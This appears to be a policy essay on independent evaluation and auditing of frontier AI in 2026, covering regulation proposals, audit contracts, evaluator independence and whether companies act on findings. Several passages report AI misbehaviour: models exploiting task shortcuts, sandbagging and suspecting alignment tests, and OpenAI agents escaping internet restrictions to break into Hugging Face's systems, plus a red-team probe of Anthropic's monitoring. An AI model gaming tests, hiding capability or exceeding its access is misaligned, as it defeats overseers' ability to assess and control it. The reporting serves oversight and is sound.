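
Malackowski and Malackowski also cite the Chicago Board of Trade, which introduced standard grades for grain because buyers had to inspect each load themselves. Its traders, like the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, acted without a federal mandate. A market for testing can therefore grow when the people who bear the losses demand it.

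### OpenAI's call for compulsory testing

In June 2026, the same week as President Trump's voluntary executive order, OpenAI asked the government to require testing of its models, which companies rarely do. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a plan for federal regulation, which Khan (2026) examines clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the plan, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and finish by a legal deadline. It could recommend changes but not block a release. Large frontier developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check their safety frameworks, controls and governance. Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

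OpenAI presents this as a matter of public interest. It argues that democratic governments should make decisions about AI safety, because AI is beginning to speed up its own development and voluntary commitments are no longer enough. It repeated the call in September, after incidents in which, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), some of its own agents went rogue.

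Some of OpenAI's requests would place a burden on the company itself. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wants a legal duty for developers to notify anyone whose systems their models break into during testing. In the same piece, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he backed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent verification organisations, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four. Two months earlier, in July, Lehane (2026) had warned states against "mission creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI still prefers federal assessments, but it has moved towards accepting state rules while Congress does nothing.

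OpenAI's support for mandatory rules may also be self-interested. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that well-resourced frontier developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that compulsory reviews would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the US market, though it says OpenAI probably has real safety concerns as well. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally funds a political group that campaigns against state AI rules.

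The claim about smaller rivals is only partly convincing. Lehane says the rules should bind a "handful" of laboratories and exempt start-ups, so most small companies would be unaffected. A company about to reach the frontier would have the most to lose, since it would face the audit and the evaluation just as it was trying to catch up. Khan compares these requirements to a tollbooth, and notes that the blueprint doesn't define the threshold or specify who would pay.

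The evidence that OpenAI wants to avoid stricter rules is stronger. Its plan would replace state laws with a federal system that Khan thinks would take years to build, because the test methods and qualified auditors don't exist yet. If Congress overrode the state laws first, there could be no working rules for a time. The plan also lets developers decide whether to release a model. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's plan concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which Khan says drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products.

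OpenAI's record best fits a company that sincerely wants regulation but prefers a version that suits it. If it only wanted to avoid state rules, it would probably not have supported bills it had once declined to endorse. It has also been reluctant to let an evaluator stop a release, which is hard to explain if it only wanted the safest system, although it could reasonably doubt that a new agency would make those decisions well.

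Khan also questions whether the plan needs private auditors. Third-party assessors are useful when there are too many assessments for a government to handle, as with the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so government staff could do the work, and no developer would be paying its own assessor. New model versions could increase the workload, so Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors may be reasonable.

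### Building a profession of AI auditors

Any of these plans would need people who can do the work. For their report *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 practitioners and experts what would turn AI assurance into a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published it with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit.

The interviewees agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience in managing risk. They thought a team should combine these skills, because one person would rarely have all of them in depth. They disagreed about what the work consists of. Those with a background in finance gave "audit" a precise regulatory meaning, while others used it as a convenient term when talking to clients.

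Nearly all of them favoured some form of certification for auditors, but they disagreed on who should award it, and many suggested their own organisation. Some doubted that clients could tell a demanding certificate from one that only looked good. Groves and colleagues also warn that a certificate can become obsolete when models change, a law lapses, or a new law requires different work. Auditors who train early therefore take the same risk as companies that test early.

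Interviewees expected the profession to grow mainly through regulation and market demand. One wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, partly because companies that expect an audit every year know what to prepare for. Most hesitated to rely on regulation, since governments were moving away from it in 2025. Illinois has since passed its audit law, so their pessimism now looks somewhat excessive, at least for frontier developers.

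One interviewee also warned that a demanding mandate can leave a few large firms with most of the work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent audits, and the interviewee thought these had mostly gone to the "Big Four" accounting firms because smaller auditors couldn't handle the logistics. If AI mandates had the same effect, developers would find it harder to change auditors, and specialist evaluators might have to work as subcontractors.

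Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, so that someone who audits lending software doesn't need the same training as someone who audits a chatbot. They also want standards for particular industries and kinds of system, public support for training, and a strong ethical culture among auditors. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that their fifteen interviewees had conflicting interests. Because the interviewees mostly work in assurance, they can describe the field's problems well but are less reliable judges of how much their clients would gain from a larger profession.

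### More audits or better ones

A mandate can increase the number of audits without ensuring that they are good. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) note that New York City's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm built to produce the required tests. Automation makes compliance cheaper, which helps small employers, but also makes it easy to stop at the legal minimum.

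An audit that meets that minimum can miss large disparities. For a tool that scores applicants, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above it. The ratio is 0.92, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 130 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues found that the measures in these audits don't reflect how employers use the tools. They also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and that some tools with acceptable ratios could fall below 0.8 if the missing applicants were counted.

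Illinois' audit has a different weakness. A developer that promises little in its safety framework can comply easily, so making careful promises could make the audit harder to pass. The White House accord specifies even less. Desai notes that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does omit these definitions.

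A mandate can lower the average quality of audits and still uncover more faults. Suppose 100 companies each have ten serious faults. Before the mandate, ten of them commission thorough audits that find eight faults each, or 80 in all. Afterwards, every company must have an audit, but a cheap one that finds two faults is enough to comply. Five of the original ten switch to the cheap audit, which leaves five thorough audits and 95 cheap ones. The audits now find 230 faults in total, although the average per audit has fallen from eight to 2.3.

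The five companies that switched are worse off, with 30 fewer faults found between them. If their products were the most dangerous, the public could be worse off too. A mandate that also set a minimum standard for the tests and required inspections of the auditors could keep those companies from cutting back.

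## Agreeing terms with the evaluator

Where no law sets a minimum standard for a test or audit, the company and its evaluator have to set one in their contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give outsiders access to confidential information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Whether an outsider should believe the result depends largely on eight contract terms.

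| Term | Weak form | Strong form | What the strong form costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company picks the tests | The company states its claim, and the evaluator picks the tests and can add more | A bigger bill, and faults it didn't ask about |
| Model version | The report names only the product | The report gives the exact version and settings, and what would make the result lapse | Retests after updates |
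| Access | The public product | Internal versions, records and staff | Staff time and a risk of leaks |
| Time | A few days before launch | Enough weeks to repeat tests and follow up surprises | A later launch |
| Payment | The last instalment depends on the client's approval | A fixed fee in advance, or money from a third party | Less leverage over slow or careless work |
| Publication | The company must approve the report | The evaluator publishes on an agreed date, whatever it finds | Customers may read a bad result |
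| Redaction | The company can cut anything, and readers aren't told | The company can cut only listed kinds of secrets, and the evaluator discloses what the cuts affect | Rivals may learn something, and readers see the gaps |
| Repeat business | The company can drop the evaluator at any time | A fixed term of several years, after which someone else chooses | It may be stuck with a poor evaluator |

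Few companies need strong terms on every point. A company that only wants to find faults doesn't need the results published, because nobody outside has to believe them, but it still needs to give the evaluator deep access and enough time.

### When the company chooses and pays

An evaluator has reason to be lenient towards a client that may hire it again. Suppose an evaluator makes £10,000 profit each year it tests Larkfield's software, and a lenient report raises the chance that Larkfield returns from 50% to 90%. Leniency then adds £4,000 to the evaluator's expected profit. If exposure would cost the evaluator £200,000 in other business, leniency is worth the risk financially whenever the chance of exposure is below 2%. Hardly anyone can repeat a private test, so the chance may well be that low.

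Even if Larkfield asks for nothing improper, the evaluator can word a finding gently or stop looking for problems once it has enough for a respectable report.

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state requires regular environmental audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Plants used to hire and pay their own auditors, who reported pollution readings to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half the plants in an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

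The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly picked 233 of them for the new system and assigned each one an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant couldn't withhold payment either. Independent engineers did "back-checks", visiting a random fifth of the audited plants soon afterwards to repeat the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

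Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change came from better incentives rather than better firms.

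The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from a truthful report. The researchers tested their changes as a package, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

### What carries over to AI

Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy. Larkfield could pay a second firm to rerun a random sample of the test and tell the first firm about this in advance. If one report in five faced a back-check that always exposed leniency, a lenient evaluator would face an expected loss of £40,000 for a gain of £4,000. But while the Gujarat engineers had a settled way to measure soot, two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores from the same model. A back-check therefore has to use the same test protocol and the same version of the model, which the company must keep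 available.

Random assignment requires a pool of evaluators who can do the same job. Such a pool may exist for bias audits of hiring software, but few organisations can assess frontier models. Larkfield could get part of the benefit by letting the housing association choose from three qualified evaluators. This would stop Larkfield from picking the most lenient one, though it might have to pay for the most expensive.

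Paying evaluators from a central fund would require companies to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum arrange the first contributions. Philanthropy has funded such assessments so far, but the article calls this support unpredictable and insufficient. The Forum is an industry body, so the fund would resemble Gujarat's only if someone else chose the evaluators.

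The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to repeat with AI evaluations. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant, so truthful readings mattered to the owners. A truthful report about an AI product changes the developer's behaviour only if a customer, an insurer or a regulator would act on it.

### Stating what the evaluator will test

An honest evaluator can still mislead readers by testing something other than what the company claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that every report state the claim its tests can support.

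If the claim is that a model can or can't do something dangerous, OpenAI recommends the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use. If the claim is that one model beats another, the evaluator should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget. If the claim is that safeguards work, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary would have the resources for.

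Evaluation results depend heavily on the "harness", OpenAI's word for the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around a model. A harness that saves progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler harness.

Test results also depend on the token budget, which limits how much text a model can process. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated break-ins, models' performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that wants a reassuring safety result could therefore get one by commissioning a test with a small budget. OpenAI recommends that in such cases the report describe the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

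OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds at a break-in on 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $250 on average. Many criminals could afford that, though a 2% success rate on its own sounds reassuring.

The evaluator also needs time to read samples of the model's work, because several things can distort a score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Models can also refuse tasks they are able to do, or recognise a problem from their training data. Some test problems have missing files or wrong answers.

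A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning traces, or chain of thought, showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control version. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this, so the contract should give evaluators access to the traces. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5.

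Much of this advice makes OpenAI's own models look more dangerous, which is a reason to take it seriously, but one part could favour the company. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its coding agent, and suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Testing OpenAI's models in the software its customers use makes sense, but a buyer comparing them with a rival's models should ask for a second harness, in case OpenAI's models do better in Codex.

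The playbook covers method but not payment or the right to publish, so a company could follow all of it and still suppress the report.

A small company's written claim can be short. Larkfield might claim that version 4.2, with default settings, misses fewer than 2% of urgent repair requests from housing associations in England. The evaluator then chooses the requests for the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. Larkfield could limit the cost by setting aside a fixed share of the budget, say a fifth, for whatever the evaluator decides to pursue.

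Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding come with the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Larkfield's result might lapse when the company replaces the underlying AI model, but stay valid when it redesigns the menus.

### How much the evaluator can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence a frontier audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they accept less without verification and examine the company as a whole.

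The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

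Suppose a developer says its AI agents caused three security incidents last year. An auditor who mostly relies on the company would check that its summary of the three incidents makes sense. A more demanding auditor would read the original records and interview the staff involved. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had deleted the record of a fourth incident, which is far harder. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

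Many of the paper's authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo, that evaluate, audit or insure AI companies, so they have an interest in deeper and more frequent audits. The paper's audit levels are still useful to a buyer, who can ask a developer which level its audit reached.

Companies worry that evaluators with deep access may leak secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too sensitive for outsiders to read.

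Evaluators also have information to protect, such as held-out tasks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has concentrated on developers' security and often overlooked that of evaluators. The contract should bar the company from logging held-out tasks or training on them. Keeping tasks secret also makes it harder for the company to dispute errors, so the evaluator could release a few tasks the model failed for checking once the scores are final.

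In-depth evaluations take time. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted about as long as the gap between OpenAI's last two flagship releases. An evaluation that long suits questions about a whole company, but few developers would delay releasing a single model for it.

### Agreeing to publish a bad result

Promising to publish is risky even for a company with a good product. Suppose Larkfield's software misses 1% of urgent requests, well within the housing association's limit of 2%. Larkfield orders a test on 240 urgent requests, which can show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2% only if the software misses at most one. There is about a 69% chance that it will miss two or more, and Larkfield would then have to publish a result that doesn't show its software meets the limit.

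A larger test reduces this risk. With 1,000 urgent requests, the software could miss up to 12 and still pass, and it would pass about 79% of the time. But if one request in twenty is urgent, Larkfield would need to collect 20,000 requests.

A cheaper solution is to agree in advance that the report will give the observed rate and its margin of error instead of a pass or fail. Two misses in 240 would then appear as a miss rate of 0.8%, with an upper limit of about 2.6%. The housing association might well accept that.

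The contract also has to let the company correct mistakes without letting it soften the conclusions. It could give Larkfield ten working days to point out factual errors and confidential details, and then let the evaluator decide what to change. The terms of METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol protected the conclusions less, because OpenAI's staff had to approve the report, although they changed no conclusions.

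A company that can't accept this could still let the evaluator announce that a test took place and which version it covered. Customers could then ask for the result and take a refusal into account. The announcements would also make it harder for the company to run many tests and publish only the best result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment shows both what strong terms can achieve and what their limits are. As usual, METR took no payment, and it used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. It interviewed staff, examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and internal AI use, and read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

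METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

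METR settled on "around twice" and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this guess was substantially uncertain.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI in August, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private risk report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but only someone who had seen the private report could tell how close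 the estimate was to two.

Anthropic's redactions removed most of the best evidence. Anthropic told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, because METR was studying how Anthropic improves its models so quickly, which rivals would like to know. But Anthropic could also have used its redaction rights to hide something embarrassing, and readers have to trust that METR would have objected.

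METR had some protection because it could state its overall conclusions about risk freely and list in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different figure.

Earlier work with developers had involved fewer important redactions. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its assessment of four developers had no redactions that mattered to the conclusions beyond those noted in the text.

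Cotra objects to this kind of arrangement in general. She argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on an assessor's opaque judgement, so the evidence should be public. Her argument is strong for a new field with no settled methods, where a conclusion is hard to judge without the reasoning behind it. Yet readers act on such conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report led many people to expect rapid AI self-improvement sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report and the public gets a redacted one.

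### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished that assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

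Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw.

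Gyges is right that METR can report a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it. The complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to settle. METR published a review in May that found Anthropic's case inadequate, and in November it drew attention to the redactions, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But outsiders can't tell what METR might have written with fewer ties to the company.

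Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has no reported shares in the companies it evaluates, but whether it depends on them is less clear. It says that developers including Anthropic have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR takes no fees, but losing the access and tokens would still hurt its work.

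A stronger contract would guarantee access for a fixed period, say two years, and let the evaluator announce publicly if the company cut it short. The guarantee would be little burden to a company that meant to keep its promise. It would be a greater burden if the company later fell out with an evaluator it considered incompetent, so the contract could also name a neutral person to decide such disputes.

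### Auditors under the White House accord

The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire auditors, and the accord leaves the terms to the companies. It also doesn't name any auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026).

Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complains that nothing in the accord would protect an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw in a frontier model if the developer then disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and face an independent review of their work. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

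Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another audit executive, adds that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both executives' firms sell audits, so strict qualifications would bring them business. Those qualifications might also exclude specialist evaluators who know more about frontier models but lack accreditation.

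Their complaint still fits the evidence from Gujarat, where the market rewarded auditors who gave plants the readings they wanted. Brundage and colleagues ask for similar safeguards, including standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and a waiting period before staff move between a developer and its auditor. Any of the six companies could add such terms to its contract this month.

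The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights campaign group that does not sell audits, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's bias audits, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

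### Pressure on government testers

A government tester needs political support rather than repeat business from developers. CAISSI, the US centre that tests frontier models, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months.

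Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays The Information's earlier report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

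These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and none shows that anyone has changed a test result. The arrangement would still create a conflict of interest. Stan lists Kratsios among the officials who met the six companies in December to agree deadlines for the accord. If he also oversaw CAISSI, he would be promoting the companies' voluntary commitments while supervising the testers who might show that those commitments were failing.

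Some people think working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. It could use the money, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on AI systems. Until the centre resumes publishing them, a developer that wants to convince customers will need a published report from someone else, even if CAISI has tested the developer's model thoroughly.

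## Checking whether the evaluation changed anything

Strong contract terms can produce an honest report, but the company may still ignore it. How the company responds is good evidence of why it commissioned the evaluation. A company that wanted to find faults will fix them and test again, whereas the report alone is enough for one that wanted a credential.

Suppose an evaluator writes 60 messages in which tenants mention an emergency only in passing, and Larkfield's software ranks 20 of them as routine. Larkfield's engineers, who can see those messages, change the software, and it then gets only two of the 60 wrong. When the evaluator writes 60 new ones, it gets 12 wrong. The failure rate on messages the engineers hadn't seen is therefore 20%, compared with 3% on the ones they had. That is down from 33% before the change, but two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about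 10% of the time. A customer who hears that Larkfield has fixed a fault should ask who retested it and on which messages.

Leaving a fault alone can be reasonable if it is rare, harmless or very expensive to repair. A company that was serious about finding faults can usually show a list of what the evaluator found, what the company repaired and why it left the rest.

### How often companies respond in public

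The best public count of responses to frontier AI evaluations comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded to them.

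Most of the findings did not call for a response, but the researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might pose a credible safety hazard. The researchers judged hazards by the developers' own published safety frameworks, which makes it harder for developers to dismiss the findings as irrelevant. They had also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

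For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. A general promise to keep improving safety would not qualify, and neither would a repair that the company credited to its own testing.

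Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study's main limit is that it can't count private fixes. If companies had quietly repaired half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, and the study's figure would still be 14%. Companies have reasons to keep repairs quiet, since announcing one can help attackers who target older versions and claimants trying to show that the product was faulty. When an evaluator works with a developer before a release, the developer may also repair a fault before anyone writes the report, so some of the most useful evaluations may leave no adverse finding to count.

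Other gaps could make companies look better than they are. Confidentiality agreements can prevent evaluators from publishing adverse findings, including ones the company ignored. A company can also announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

The 86% therefore shows how rarely companies publicly account for their responses, but not how rarely they act. This distinction is little comfort to customers who can see only public documents, because they can't tell whether a company fixed a problem privately or didn't fix it at all.

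The figure also includes many evaluations that developers did not commission, since academics often test public models on their own initiative, so it does not show how companies treat reports they ordered. The response rate for commissioned work may well be higher, because a company that requests a test has usually assigned someone to read the result.

The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs. Casper also co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which recommends such procedures, so he already favored them before the count. The coding rules are strict, but clear enough that a developer who disagrees can point to responses the researchers missed.

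### Cases in which a company acted

Companies sometimes fix the problems that outsiders find. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the customer. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. That year, government testers also found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests, and Anthropic said this led it to restructure its safeguards.

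Such faults are fairly easy to act on, because the evaluator can demonstrate the attack and the engineers can check whether it still works. It is harder to see how to fix a weakness in a company's whole argument for safety, and the documented responses have mostly been more documents. These can give the evaluator better evidence for judging the risk, but they don't reduce it. METR (2026) gave Anthropic substantive feedback on the 11 February version of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a second version dated 3 March. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a non-public document with some of the evidence behind its claims, including the questions in its staff survey and details of its follow-up with participants.

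METR produced more concrete results in March 2026, when it played the part of a misbehaving AI agent inside Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and report that it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring. The pilot may also have helped persuade Anthropic to let METR staff in for their longer assessment of its research, which began five months later.

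The most expensive response on record followed accidents rather than evaluations. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

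Cotra writes that after this and other incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) to improve safety. A slowdown is a far bigger sacrifice for a developer than a patch. Clear public cases of an outside evaluation alone delaying a release are hard to find.

### Credibility without power

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligent AI think evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a dangerous result matters only if somebody has to act on it. An evaluator can publish a warning and the company can release the model anyway, while telling customers and legislators that independent experts tested it. Companies' own statements give some support to the claim that they use testing to reassure people. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025)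 lists the need to "foster trust" in the depth of its own evaluations as one reason for using outsiders, alongside others such as confirming safety claims and catching blind spots.

The campaigners also object that evaluation requires outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. An evaluator who finds no danger has not shown that the model is safe, and the UK's AI Security Institute accepts that its tests don't aim to designate any system as safe.

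Some argue that evaluators depend on the companies they are supposed to check, because the companies control access and staff move between the two sides. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped evaluate. Because there are so few developers to work with, an outside evaluator has a lot to lose by offending one.

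Working inside a company could deepen this dependence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He expects auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators therefore need contact with staff to be well informed, even though the friendships that result might make them lenient.

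Defenders of evaluation reply that laws can't require tests that nobody knows how to run. The EU's code of practice calls for independent evaluators and Illinois will require auditors, and both depend on organisations that learned the work while it was voluntary. Defenders also cite American drug law, which didn't require proof that a medicine works until 1962, after earlier laws had built up the regulator. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because Congress acted after a public outcry over a drug disaster, not because tests had improved.

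The claim that no rules exist is out of date, but the claim that evaluators lack power mostly still holds. An Illinois auditor will report a developer's deviations from its duties but won't decide whether a model goes on sale. The US administration, not an evaluator, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. It is harder to tell whether evaluation has drawn people and money away from campaigns for stricter laws, since nobody can observe what those people would have achieved as campaigners.

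Evaluators have also set out conditions that would make it harder to dismiss them as being there for show. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators need full editorial control and that frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder to rely on one friendly evaluator. These conditions would make a warning more believable, but they would not by themselves oblige the company to act on it.

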